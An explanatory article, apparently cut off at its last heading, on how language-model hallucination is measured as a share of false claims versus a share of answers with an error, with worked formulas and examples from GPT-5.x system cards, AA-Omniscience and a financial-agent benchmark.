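# Measuring factual error in language models: the error rate per claim and the share of answers containing an error

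## The two error rates and how each is calculated

Large language models sometimes make false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations. A developer can report how often this happens as the share of a model's individual claims that are false, or as the share of its answers that contain at least one false claim. The two rates can change by very different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it tended to make more claims per answer.

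### What each measure counts

A claim is a single statement in an answer that someone can check as true or false. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the year. A response is a model's complete answer to one prompt, whether a single date or a six-page biography. The grader is the person or model that decides whether a claim is true.

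Suppose a test collects R responses. Call the number of checked claims in a given response n, and the number of those that are false f. Adding up over the whole test gives N claims, of which F are false. The main measures are then:

- Claim-level error rate = F / N, the false claims divided by all checked claims.
- Response-level error rate = (number of responses with f of 1 or more) / R.
- Errors per response = F / R.
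- Factual precision of a response = (its supported claims) / n.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of legal question-answering systems that look up documents before they answer, reports both error rates. It calls the error rate per claim the "density" of hallucination and the share of answers containing an error its "frequency".

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines factual precision as the number of true claims in a response divided by the total number of claims. If the grader calls every claim either true or false, this equals one minus the claim-level error rate. The two can differ when the grader has a third option. In some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader could mark a claim as true, false or unsure. If a response has 20 claims, of which 17 are marked true, 1 false and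 2 unsure, its claim-level error rate is 1/20, or 5%. Its factual precision is 17/20, or 85%, and one minus that is 15%.

So the way two doubtful claims are counted can triple the apparent error rate. The legal study reports rates calculated both ways. Its main rates include claims that the reference answer either contradicts or doesn't support, while its strict rates include only the contradicted claims. The strict version is closer to what "false" ordinarily means, though an unsupported claim in legal advice can still do harm.

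### One small example

Suppose a test has two responses. Response X is short and makes 2 claims, 1 of which is false. Response Y is long and makes 38 claims, 1 of which is false. The grader labels every claim true or false.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate, all claims pooled | (1 + 1) / (2 + 38) | 5% |
| Claim-level error rate, averaged over responses | (50% + 2.6%) / 2 | 26.3% |
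| Response-level error rate | 2 / 2 | 100% |
| Errors per response | 2 / 2 | 1 |
| Factual precision, all claims pooled | 38 / 40 | 95% |
| Factual precision, averaged over responses | (50% + 97.4%) / 2 | 73.7% |

This model's error rate can correctly be reported as 5%, 26.3% or 100%, depending on what is sampled. A claim drawn at random from all 40 has a 5% chance of being false. If we first draw a response at random and then draw a claim from it, the chance is 26.3%. Every response contains at least one error, so the chance that a randomly drawn response contains an error is 100%.

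Errors per response gets less attention than the two rates, but it relates them to response length. It equals the pooled claim-level rate multiplied by the average number of claims per response, here 5% × 20 = 1. This relation is useful when a developer publishes only some of the numbers. For instance, OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows each model's share of incorrect claims, share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim, and number of correct claims per response. If the pooled error rate is 5% and the average response has 19 correct claims, it has 19 / 0.95 = 20 claims in total, 1 of which is false.

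Models with the same share of responses containing an error can also differ in their number of errors per response. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 responses from three tools to queries about supplied documents, and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them. Gemini and ChatGPT both had hallucinations in 40% of their responses (4 of 10 for Gemini, 6 of 15 for ChatGPT). But the Gemini responses with hallucinations had 4 on average, and the ChatGPT ones had 1.5. Multiplying each average by 40% gives 1.6 hallucinations per response for Gemini, nearly three times ChatGPT's 0.6. Google's NotebookLM had hallucinations in 2 of its 15 responses, with an average of 3 in those responses, or 0.4 per response overall. These samples are too small to rank the tools.

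### Pooling claims or averaging over responses

The table has two rows for the claim-level error rate because there are two ways to combine responses, and they give very different results (5% and 26.3%).

Pooling divides the total number of errors by the total number of claims, so each response is weighted in proportion to its number of claims. Response X supplies 2 of the 40 claims, so its error rate of 50% gets a weight of 5%. Response Y supplies the other 38, so its rate of 2.6% gets a weight of 95%. The pooled error rate is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2.6%, which is 5%. Averaging over responses instead calculates each response's rate first, then gives every response the same weight, here one half.

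The two methods agree if every response has the same number of claims or, more generally, if a response's error rate is uncorrelated with its number of claims. The average is higher than the pooled rate when shorter responses have higher error rates, as in the example, and lower when longer responses do.

This can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model answers the same two prompts with responses of the same lengths. It gets both claims in its short response right and 4 of the 38 claims in its long response wrong. Its pooled rate is 4/40, or 10%, twice the first model's 5%. Its average over responses is (0% + 10.5%) / 2, or 5.3%, about a fifth of the first model's 26.3%. Its response-level rate is 50%, compared with the first model's 100%. The second model is therefore less reliable by the pooled rate but more reliable by the other two measures.

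Pooling the claims from all responses suits a reader who wants to know how much of the text a model produces is false, but a few very long responses can determine the result. Averaging the error rates of individual responses suits a reader who cares about the typical response, but it gives a two-claim response as much weight as a long biography, and a single error in the short response raises its rate by 50 percentage points.

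Published scores use both, and some do not make clear which. The legal study defines its claim-level rate over all generated claims, which is pooling. Li and colleagues compute precision within each response, and the training objective they build on a similar score takes the average over responses, so that a long response counts no more than a short one. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on AI models, is unusually explicit about a related case. In its version of GDP.pdf, a test of answers about long professional documents, a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. The company works out the pass rate of each attempt and then averages these with equal weight. (Its headline figure for the same test is the share of attempts that pass every criterion, which is the response-level idea with criteria in place of claims.)

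OpenAI is less definite about how it calculates the rate for GPT-5. It gives the hallucination rate on ChatGPT conversations as the percentage of factual claims that contain errors. This reads most naturally as a pooled rate, but OpenAI doesn't say how it averaged the results. The same is true of the claim-level error rates it reports on LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. Comparing two laboratories' claim-level rates is therefore unreliable unless both state how they combined results across responses.

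The claim-level rate can exceed the response-level rate if it is pooled over all claims, but not if it is averaged over responses. In the average, a response with an error contributes at most 100% and a response without one contributes zero. As an extreme example of pooling, suppose nine responses each make one correct claim and a tenth makes ten false claims. The pooled rate is 10/19, or 53%, while the response-level rate is 10%.

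### Short-answer tests

Many of the best-known factuality tests, including SimpleQA, avoid these complications by using fact-seeking questions with short answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced another such test for Artificial Analysis in *AA-Omniscience*. It originally had 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software engineering, each needing only a short, exact answer such as a date, a name or a number. Each response to such questions contains roughly one claim. If n is 1 for every response, N equals R, and the pooled rate, the average over responses, the response-level rate and the errors per response are all equal.

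The two error rates nearly coincide in practice, but they differ when models decline to answer. A response that says "I don't know" makes no factual claim about the subject, so it adds nothing to the claim count, but it still counts as a response. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 with one claim each, and gets 12 wrong. Its claim-level error rate is 12/60, or 20%, and its response-level error rate is 12/100, or 12%. Averaging the error rates of individual responses requires a rule for responses without claims, because zero divided by zero is undefined. The evaluator can leave these responses out or assign them a value. In one of their training rewards, Li and colleagues give a response without claims a truthfulness score of zero, the same as a response whose claims all score zero.

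In long answers, the two rates differ for a more basic reason. Response Y has 37 true claims and 1 false one, but it counts as a response with an error just as it would if all 38 were false. Short-answer tests can't reproduce this because each answer contains only about one claim. Even a large improvement on SimpleQA wouldn't show whether a model's long answers have become more likely to be free of errors, which is the comparison that made the GPT-5.5 figures look odd.

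### Other figures called a "hallucination rate"

The term "hallucination rate" refers to different measures in different sources. OpenAI uses it for a share of claims, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* uses it for a share of responses, and some short-answer tests use it for a measure that is neither of these.

Even within one document, the denominator can be unclear. OpenAI's GPT-5 report lists an accuracy of 22% and a hallucination rate of 26% on SimpleQA for the smaller model gpt-5-thinking-mini, but doesn't state what the 26% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all questions, the model got 26% of them wrong and left about half unanswered. If it is a percentage of the questions the model attempted, the model attempted only about 30% of all questions and got about 8% of all questions wrong. Both readings are consistent with the reported numbers and with OpenAI's remark that the model had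 become much better at abstaining.

AA-Omniscience has a third denominator, and its owner states it clearly. The test gives models no search tools and instructs them to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts each response into correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate as the incorrect answers out of all responses that were not correct:

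Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula does not include correct answers. It measures whether a model guesses or holds back when it does not have the right answer, which is useful to know but differs from how often the model is wrong.

The difference matters a lot for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best accuracy on the test so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) repeated these figures without explaining the denominator, so a reader could easily have concluded that 86% of the model's answers were made up. The two figures add up to 143%, which hints that they cannot be shares of the same total.

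GPT-5.5 answered 57 of every 100 questions correctly. Of the other 43, it answered 86% wrongly, which is about 37% of all questions. For the remaining 6%, it gave a partly correct answer or none. Leaving the partly correct answers aside, about 39% of the answers it gave were wrong. Both error rates are bad, though the test is deliberately hard, and both are far below 86%.

The choice of denominator can even reverse the ranking of two models. Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, a smaller share than GPT-5.5, because it abstained far more often. But it answered only 16% correctly, so about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Someone who reads every answer would find Haiku less reliable, though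 its hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5.5's.

The rate can also rise when the number of errors stays the same. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 30/60, or 50%. If its successor also gets 20 of the declined questions right, the totals become 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 declined, and the hallucination rate rises to 30/40, or 75%.

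Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set with a new one of 3,000 questions, and it warns that scores from the old set, such as the 86%, are not directly comparable with scores from the new one. The definition of the rate has stayed the same. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember patients' information, also leaves correct answers out of the calculation. It divides the number of incorrect responses in which the model did not refuse by the total number of incorrect responses. By this formula, a model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last one has a hallucination rate of 100%.

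## How more claims can cancel a gain in accuracy

Every claim in a response is another chance to be wrong, so a model that makes more claims needs a lower error rate per claim to keep the same share of its responses free of errors. How much lower depends on how the errors are spread across responses. The simplest assumption is that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim in a response doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be false. Real errors aren't quite independent, but the assumption gives a simple formula that explains most of the effect.

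### The formula for independent claims

Let e be the claim-level error rate, n the number of claims in each response, and r the response-level error rate. A single claim is true with probability 1 − e. If claims are independent, two claims are both true with probability (1 − e)², and all n are true with probability (1 − e)^n. The response contains an error in every other case, so:

r = 1 − (1 − e)^n

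If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, the share of answers containing an error is 5% for answers with one claim, 23% for five, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. For 90% of fifty-claim answers to be free of errors, the model could get only about one claim in 475 wrong.

Now suppose a developer releases a new model that is more accurate per claim but also says more.

| | Older model | Newer model |
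|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 5% | 4% |
| Claims per response | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that every claim is true | 0.95^10 = 59.9% | 0.96^15 = 54.2% |
| Response-level error rate | 40.1% | 45.8% |
| False claims per response | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| True claims per response | 9.5 | 14.4 |

The newer model's claims are false a fifth less often, but more of its responses contain an error because each response has five more claims. With ten claims per response, 33.5% of its responses would have contained an error.

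The newer model's average response has 4.9 more true claims and only 0.1 more false ones than the older model's. This makes it better for someone collecting leads to check, but worse for someone who will forward the whole answer to a client without reading it.

The growth in claims that exactly cancels the gain follows from setting the two response-level rates equal. If the new model has error rate e' and makes n' claims, the rates are equal when (1 − e')^n' = (1 − e)^n. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

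n' / n = ln(1 − e) / ln(1 − e')

If the error rate per claim falls from 5% to 4%, this ratio is 0.0513 / 0.0408, or about 1.26. The newer model could make 26% more claims per answer, or about 12.6 instead of 10, before the share of its answers containing an error rose to the older model's 40.1%.

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the break-even ratio is close to e / e', here 1.25. At that ratio, the number of false claims per response, n × e, stays the same. If errors are independent, the response-level rate therefore depends mostly on that number. A developer who halves the claim-level rate can roughly double the number of claims without changing the share of responses that contain an error.

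### More right answers and more wrong ones

OpenAI described a similar trade-off a year before GPT-5.5. Its *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025) compared the reasoning model o3 with an earlier one, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. According to the card, o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so made more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. Accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3, while the hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33% (card's table, reproduced in Willison, 2025).

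If each PersonQA answer contains about one claim, o3 can only have made more claims than o1 by declining fewer questions. The card doesn't state the denominators clearly, but if the shares of right and wrong answers are both out of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and o3 attempted 92%. Of the 29 percentage points added, 12 were right answers and 17 were wrong. The error rate among attempted answers also rose, from 25% to 36%.

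On this reading, the number of claims can't fully explain o3's higher hallucination rate. Its claims were also less accurate on average, perhaps because the questions o1 had declined were harder. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the result and described the effect as minor on SimpleQA.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

For the GPT-5.5 comparison, by contrast, OpenAI reports that claims became more accurate. The previous release had a similar but smaller gap between the improvement per claim and the improvement per response. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it said that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses 18% less likely to contain any errors. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 comparisons both used prompts from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and these prompts are harder than ordinary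 ones.

OpenAI worded the two claim-level results differently. GPT-5.4's claims were "33% less likely to be false", and GPT-5.5's were "23% more likely to be factually correct". Taken literally, the second phrase means that GPT-5.5's share of correct claims was 1.23 times GPT-5.4's. Since GPT-5.5's share can't exceed 100%, GPT-5.4's accuracy on these prompts would have been at most 100 / 1.23, or 81.3%.

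It is possible that GPT-5.4's accuracy was 81.3% or lower on hard prompts, but this would have odd consequences. If it was exactly 81.3%, GPT-5.5 would make no errors, which contradicts the small change in the share of its responses containing an error. If GPT-5.4's accuracy was 70%, GPT-5.5's would be 86.1%, and the share of claims that are false would have fallen by more than half. With ten independent claims per response, 97% of GPT-5.4's responses would then have contained an error. GPT-5.5 would have to make about 19 claims per response, nearly twice as many, for its responses to contain an error only 3% less often.

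The other reading is that GPT-5.5's claims were false 23% less often. OpenAI probably meant this, because it matches the wording for GPT-5.4 and requires no such jump in the number of claims. The calculations below use this reading.

The text of the card gives relative changes without the rates behind them, but the formula still shows how much the number of claims would have to grow from different starting points. Solving it for n gives n = ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − e). Dividing the new model's number of claims by the old one's gives:

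n' / n = [ln(1 − r') / ln(1 − r)] × [ln(1 − e) / ln(1 − e')]

The second bracket is the break-even ratio. For a 23% fall in a small error rate, it is about 1 / 0.77, or 1.30. The first bracket accounts for the small fall in the response-level rate. If that rate was 50% for GPT-5.4, a 3% fall takes it to 48.5%, and the first bracket is ln(0.515) / ln(0.5), or 0.957. The product is 1.24, so GPT-5.5 would have made about 24% more claims per response. The increase would be 26% if the starting rate was 20%, and 21% if it was 80%.

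These figures are for responses with many claims. If GPT-5.4 made only ten claims per response, they would be 26%, 25% and 23%, so the number of claims GPT-5.4 makes barely affects the result. If errors are independent, OpenAI's explanation works only if GPT-5.5 makes roughly a quarter more claims than GPT-5.4, which is plausible.

If GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response and half of its responses contained an error, it would make 9.3 true claims and 0.67 false ones in an average response. GPT-5.5 would make 11.9 true claims and 0.65 false ones, giving the reader more correct information but almost the same number of errors.

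Published response lengths are only a rough check. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.5's average response was 2% longer than GPT-5.4's, and on the version for clinicians it was 15% longer. Both increases are below a quarter, but length was measured in characters, not claims, and health questions may differ from the conversations that users flagged.

The lengths for GPT-5.4 are even harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives an average HealthBench response of 3,311 characters, 24% longer than GPT-5.2's. Seven weeks later, after OpenAI had updated its version of the test, the GPT-5.5 card listed GPT-5.4 at 2,275 characters, 14% shorter than GPT-5.2. An estimate of the growth in claims based on these lengths could therefore show an increase or a decrease, depending on which card is used.

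The number of correct claims per response, which OpenAI charted for GPT-5, would show directly how much of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came from extra claims.

Chance may also account for much of the 3% fall. If GPT-5.4 had an error in 80% of its responses, a 3% fall would be only 2.4 percentage points. With separate samples for the two models, OpenAI would need about 2,200 responses from each to rule out no change at the 95% confidence level. Testing both models on the same conversations reduces the number needed, but OpenAI doesn't report in the card how many conversations it used.

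### When most responses already contain an error

The error rate per claim can fall more than the share of responses containing an error even if the number of claims doesn't grow. When most responses contain several errors, a model can make far fewer false claims while few of its responses become error-free, so the share containing an error stays close to its maximum.

Correcting a false claim lowers the response-level rate only if the response had no other false claims. A small random cut in errors therefore lowers the rate in proportion to the share of flawed responses that have exactly one error. If errors are independent and each response makes many claims, that share is 89% when a fifth of responses contain an error, 69% when half do, 40% when four fifths do, and 8% when 98% do.

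The table applies this to the two OpenAI comparisons. It assumes independent claims and many claims per response.

| Response-level rate of the earlier model | Fall in that rate from 23% fewer false claims, with no extra claims | Growth in claims needed for GPT-5.5's 3% fall | Fall in that rate from 33% fewer false claims, with no extra claims | Growth in claims needed for GPT-5.4's 18% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
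| 20% | 21% | +26% | 31% | +20% |
| 50% | 17% | +24% | 26% | +14% |
| 80% | 11% | +21% | 18% | −1% |
| 90% | 8% | +16% | 13% | −13% |
| 98% | 3% | 0% | 5% | −38% |

If GPT-5.2 had an error in 80% of its responses, saturation alone explains the GPT-5.4 result. A model with 33% fewer false claims and the same number of claims would have an error in 66% of its responses, a relative fall of 18%, which matches what OpenAI reported. If GPT-5.2's rate was 90%, GPT-5.4 must have made fewer claims. In its announcement, OpenAI did not explain the gap between the 33% and 18% reductions, and an increase in claims is only one possible explanation.

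Saturation is a weaker explanation for GPT-5.5. Without extra claims, its 3% fall would require GPT-5.4 to have had an error in about 98% of its responses. A rate that high is possible on prompts that users had flagged, but it is hard to reconcile with the previous comparison, in which GPT-5.2's rate was 18 / 82, or 22%, higher than GPT-5.4's. If the two tests used similar prompts, a 98% rate for GPT-5.4 would put GPT-5.2's above 100%. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.4's rate was at most 82%, and GPT-5.5 must have made about 20% more claims, or its errors must have been distributed differently across its responses.

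If the prompts were similar, the two results can be combined. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the error rate per claim would have fallen by 48% (0.67 × 0.77 ≈ 0.52), and the share of responses containing an error would have fallen by 20% (0.82 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80).

In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi also attributed the small response-level gain to an increase in claims, and remarked that prompts on which an older model had failed should slightly favour any new one.

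The response-level rate may have improved substantially in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August versions of its models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced "factual error rates" by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. OpenAI measured both the error rate per claim and the share of responses containing an error, but doesn't state in the card whether the 60% applies to each.

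If the error rate per claim fell by 60% and the number of claims stayed the same, the response-level rate would fall by 57% if it started at 20%, by 52% from 50%, and by 41% from 80%. With a starting response-level rate of 50%, the newer model would have to make about 20% fewer claims for both rates to fall by 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses on the main HealthBench test were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The match may be a coincidence, since the prompts were different, but it illustrates how making fewer claims can lower the response-level rate by more than the gain in accuracy per claim would alone.

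### When errors occur together

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that errors are independent. A model that misidentifies a person in its first sentence will probably get the birthplace and career wrong too. Models also make more errors on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. For both reasons, false claims cluster in the same responses.

The number of claims and the claim-level error rate do not determine the response-level rate, which also depends on how the false claims are distributed across responses. Suppose 100 responses contain 20 claims each, and 5% of the claims are false, for a total of 100 false claims. If five responses contain all 100, the response-level rate is 5%. If every response contains exactly one, the rate is 100%.

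In general, with n claims in every response:

e ≤ r ≤ min(1, n × e)

The lower limit holds because responses average n × e false claims and none can contain more than n, so at least a share e of responses must contain an error. The upper limit holds because every flawed response contains at least one false claim. If errors are independent, the share in this example is 64%, well inside the limits.

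However errors are distributed across responses, the share of responses containing an error equals the average number of errors per response divided by the average number in responses that have any. Suppose the overall average is one error per response. If errors are independent, the responses with errors have 1.6 each on average. If those responses actually average 3, only a third of all responses contain an error.

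The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe cases between the limits. Each response has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean e, and each claim in that response is false with that probability. The correlation ρ (rho) between any two claims in the same response measures the strength of clustering. The claims are independent when ρ = 0, and every response is either entirely true or entirely false when ρ = 1.

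With e = 5% and ρ = 0.2, a randomly chosen claim has a 5% chance of being false, but the chance rises to 24% if another claim in the same response is false. The error rate of an individual response is below 1% for about 55% of responses and above 20% for about 8%.

The distribution has two parameters, α = e(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − e)(1 − ρ)/ρ, here 0.2 and 3.8. The first claim is true with probability β / (α + β), or 3.8/4, which is 95%. If it is true, the response is more likely to be a reliable one, and the probability for the next claim rises to 4.8/5, or 96%. After nine true claims, the tenth is true with probability 12.8/13, or 98.5%. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all n claims are true:

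r = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + n − 1) / (α + β + n − 1)]

For 20 claims, this gives a response-level rate of 32%, half what it would be if errors were independent. The table keeps the claim-level rate at 5% and varies only how much the errors cluster.

| Correlation within a response | Response-level error rate, 20 claims | Average false claims in a flawed response |
|---|---|---|
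| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 lowers the share of responses containing an error by 13 percentage points. Applying the independence formula to a published claim-level error rate will therefore probably overstate that share, perhaps by a factor of two.

Extra claims raise the response-level error rate less when errors are clustered, because an extra claim in a reliable response is unlikely to be false, and an extra error in an already flawed response doesn't change the rate. In the earlier comparison, the response-level rate rose from 40.1% to 45.8% as the model went from 10 claims with a 5% error rate to 15 claims with a 4% error rate. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls slightly, from 23.9% to 23.6%, and the number of claims can grow by about 56%, instead of 26%, before it cancels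 the gain in accuracy. With complete clustering, the number of claims has no effect, and the response-level rate falls from 5% to 4% along with the claim-level rate.

This means OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.5 requires a larger increase in claims. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per response, 5% of them false, with a correlation of 0.2. If GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false, it would have to make about 35 claims per response, or 74% more, for the share of responses containing an error to fall by only 3%. A 25% increase would be far too small if the correlation stayed the same.

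But the correlation can change, because a new model can remove some kinds of error and leave others. Suppose that, of 100 responses with 20 claims each, 10 contain seven false claims and 30 contain one. That again makes 100 false claims, and 40% of the responses contain an error. A new model that removes 23 false claims cuts the claim-level rate by 23%. The response-level rate stays at 40% if all 23 come from the ten worst responses and each of those still has at least one error, but it falls to 17% if they all come from responses with a single error.

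So the same claim-level gain, with the same number of claims, can leave the response-level rate unchanged or cut it by more than half. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 makes more claims gives a reason to expect a gap. To establish that the extra claims explain the whole gap, as the card's wording suggests, OpenAI would still need to show how many claims each model made and how the false ones were distributed.

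### When response lengths vary

The calculations so far use the same number of claims for every response. Real responses vary from one line to several pages, and this variation lowers the response-level rate even if every claim is independent and equally likely to be false.

Suppose half of a model's responses make 2 claims and the other half make 38, for an average of 20. With an error rate of 5% per claim, 9.8% of the short responses and 85.8% of the long ones contain an error. Overall, 47.8% of all responses contain an error, compared with 64.2% if every response made 20 claims. The share is lower because many of the false claims in the long responses fall in responses that already contain another one.

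Under the independence formula, 1 − (1 − e)^n, each added claim raises the chance of an error by less than the one before it. Moving claims from short responses to long ones therefore lowers the average chance of an error. So when responses differ in their number of claims, putting the average number into the formula overestimates the share of responses that contain an error.

The effect also depends on which responses grow. If a new model adds ten claims to each short response, the average rises from 20 to 25 and the response-level rate rises from 47.8% to 65.9%. If it adds the ten claims to each long response instead, the average is again 25, but the rate rises only to 50.6%. Adding detail to one-line answers will therefore cancel far more of a model's gain in accuracy than lengthening its long reports, even if the total number of claims rises by a quarter in both cases.

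## Answer length and where errors fall in practice

Real answers could depart from the independence formula because errors cluster, or because claims become less reliable as an answer gets longer. In the second case, the share of answers containing an error would rise faster than the formula predicts. Recent studies show signs of both patterns.

### Eighteen systems and 230 financial requests

In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates on the same long answers. They selected 230 requests that people had made to financial AI systems, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. The simplest requests were for a single fact, such as whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are different funds, and the hardest were for a full valuation of a company.

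Eighteen configurations answered every request, producing 4,140 responses. A configuration is a language model with a given reasoning setting and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools such as web search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each appear with four harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Sol with three.

One model split each response into claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. Another then judged every claim in two stages. It looked for support in the trace, which is the record of everything the system had retrieved or calculated. It also judged whether the claim was true, and searched for outside evidence when the trace was insufficient or contradictory. Each claim ended up in one of four groups:

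- Grounded: the trace supports the claim.
- Verified but ungrounded: the trace doesn't support the claim, but other evidence does.
- Unverified: the trace doesn't support the claim, and other evidence neither confirms nor refutes it.
- Hallucinated: the trace doesn't support the claim, and other evidence contradicts it.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote that shares in the toy maker Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year. The documents it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%, so this claim counts as hallucinated. In another answer it wrote that core property assets yield 5 to 5.5% when interest rates are high. Most of the sources gave higher yields, but a few deals were near 5%, so the claim counts as unverified.

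Financial experts labelled a sample of the claims and agreed with the grading model about 92% of the time at each stage, roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

A false claim counts as grounded, not hallucinated, if the system repeated it from a document it retrieved. One response gave average inflation from 1915 to 1970 as 3%, a figure from someone's reading notes, though the book the notes described gives about 2.5%. Kimi K3 made 23 false claims of this kind and about 75 hallucinated ones, so its hallucination rate leaves out nearly a quarter of the false claims the grader found.

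Zhou and colleagues analyzed length using the broader category of "unconfirmed" claims, which combines hallucinated and unverified claims. About nine in ten of Kimi K3's unconfirmed claims are unverified, and many of those may be true. The length results therefore describe claims that a checker couldn't confirm, and are only indirect evidence about false claims.

### Kimi K3's short and long answers

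Zhou and colleagues divided Kimi K3's responses into quarters by number of claims. The share of responses with an unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the quarter with the fewest claims to 81% in the quarter with the most. The share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% across the quarters. Each quarter has about 58 responses, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise of 38 percentage points.

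The arithmetic predicts this pattern for claims of constant reliability, but the shares of responses with an unconfirmed claim are lower than the independence formula gives. Kimi K3 made an average of 72.9 claims per response, and 4.25% of them were unconfirmed. From those figures, the formula gives an unconfirmed claim in 96% of responses, but the observed share was 61%. The quarter of responses with the most claims must average at least 72.9 claims each. Even if every response in that quarter had exactly that many, and only 3.6% of the claims were unconfirmed, the formula would give 93%, compared with the observed 81%.

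Clustering of unconfirmed claims within responses can account for the shortfall. In the beta-binomial model, a share of 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between claims in the same response, if every response makes 72.9 claims. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because variation in length also reduces the share. Responses with at least one unconfirmed claim had 5.1 on average, compared with the 3.2 expected if claims were independent.

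However, the quarters contain different questions, and harder questions may get longer answers. Across the 18 configurations, an average of 12.2% of responses to the simplest requests contained a hallucinated claim, compared with 19.6% of responses to the most complex. Zhou and colleagues warn that the association with length is not necessarily causal.

The rise is more likely due to the larger number of claims in long answers than to difficulty. If difficulty were the main reason, we would expect the individual claims in long answers to be less reliable too, and they barely were. The nearly constant error rate per claim still doesn't show that lengthening a given answer leaves the accuracy of its claims unchanged, because two effects could cancel out. For example, questions about heavily covered companies might get long answers full of easily confirmed figures, while the extra claims in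 any one answer might be wrong more often than the rest.

If anything, the grading procedure put long answers at a disadvantage, because the grader had the same time limit for each of Kimi K3's responses, whatever their length, and had to leave a claim unverified if it lacked evidence for it.

### One model in four harnesses

Every configuration answered the same 230 questions, so differences in the questions can't explain differences between configurations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the most useful case because its number of claims per response varied threefold depending on the harness.

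| Harness for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claims per response | Share of claims hallucinated | Share of responses with a hallucinated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 41.6 | 0.92% | 27.4% |
| Codex CLI | 70.3 | 0.26% | 13.0% |
| DSH | 81.9 | 0.61% | 31.3% |
| Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 41.7% |

Comparing DSH with Pi is close to a controlled test of how the number of claims affects the response-level rate, because their claim-level rates are almost equal. With Pi, the model made 55% more claims, and the share of its responses containing a hallucinated claim was a third higher. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two shares is 2 to 19 percentage points. The independence formula gives shares of 39% for DSH and 55% for Pi. Both are too high, but the relative increase between them, 38%, is close to the actual 33%. So the formula can predict fairly well how much extra claims raise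 the response-level rate, even when it predicts the rate itself poorly.

The model's claims were hallucinated about 50% more often with WorkBuddy than with Pi. However, fewer of its responses with WorkBuddy contained a hallucinated claim, because those responses made a third as many claims.

Length is far from the only influence, though. The model made 69% more claims with Codex CLI than with WorkBuddy, but less than half as many of its responses contained a hallucinated claim. It also made a median of 75 tool calls per response with Codex CLI, compared with 22 with WorkBuddy. Because the harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, even comparing DSH with Pi does not isolate the effect of length.

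Products with the same response-level rate can also have different claim-level rates. DuMate, a Chinese agent, and DeepSeek with Pi each had a hallucinated claim in 41.7% of their responses. But 2.38% of DuMate's claims were hallucinated, nearly four times DeepSeek's 0.62%, and DuMate made fewer than a third as many claims. DuMate is therefore much riskier for someone who looks up one figure in a report.

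Across all 18 configurations, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, and between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim.

### A few questions hold most of the unconfirmed claims

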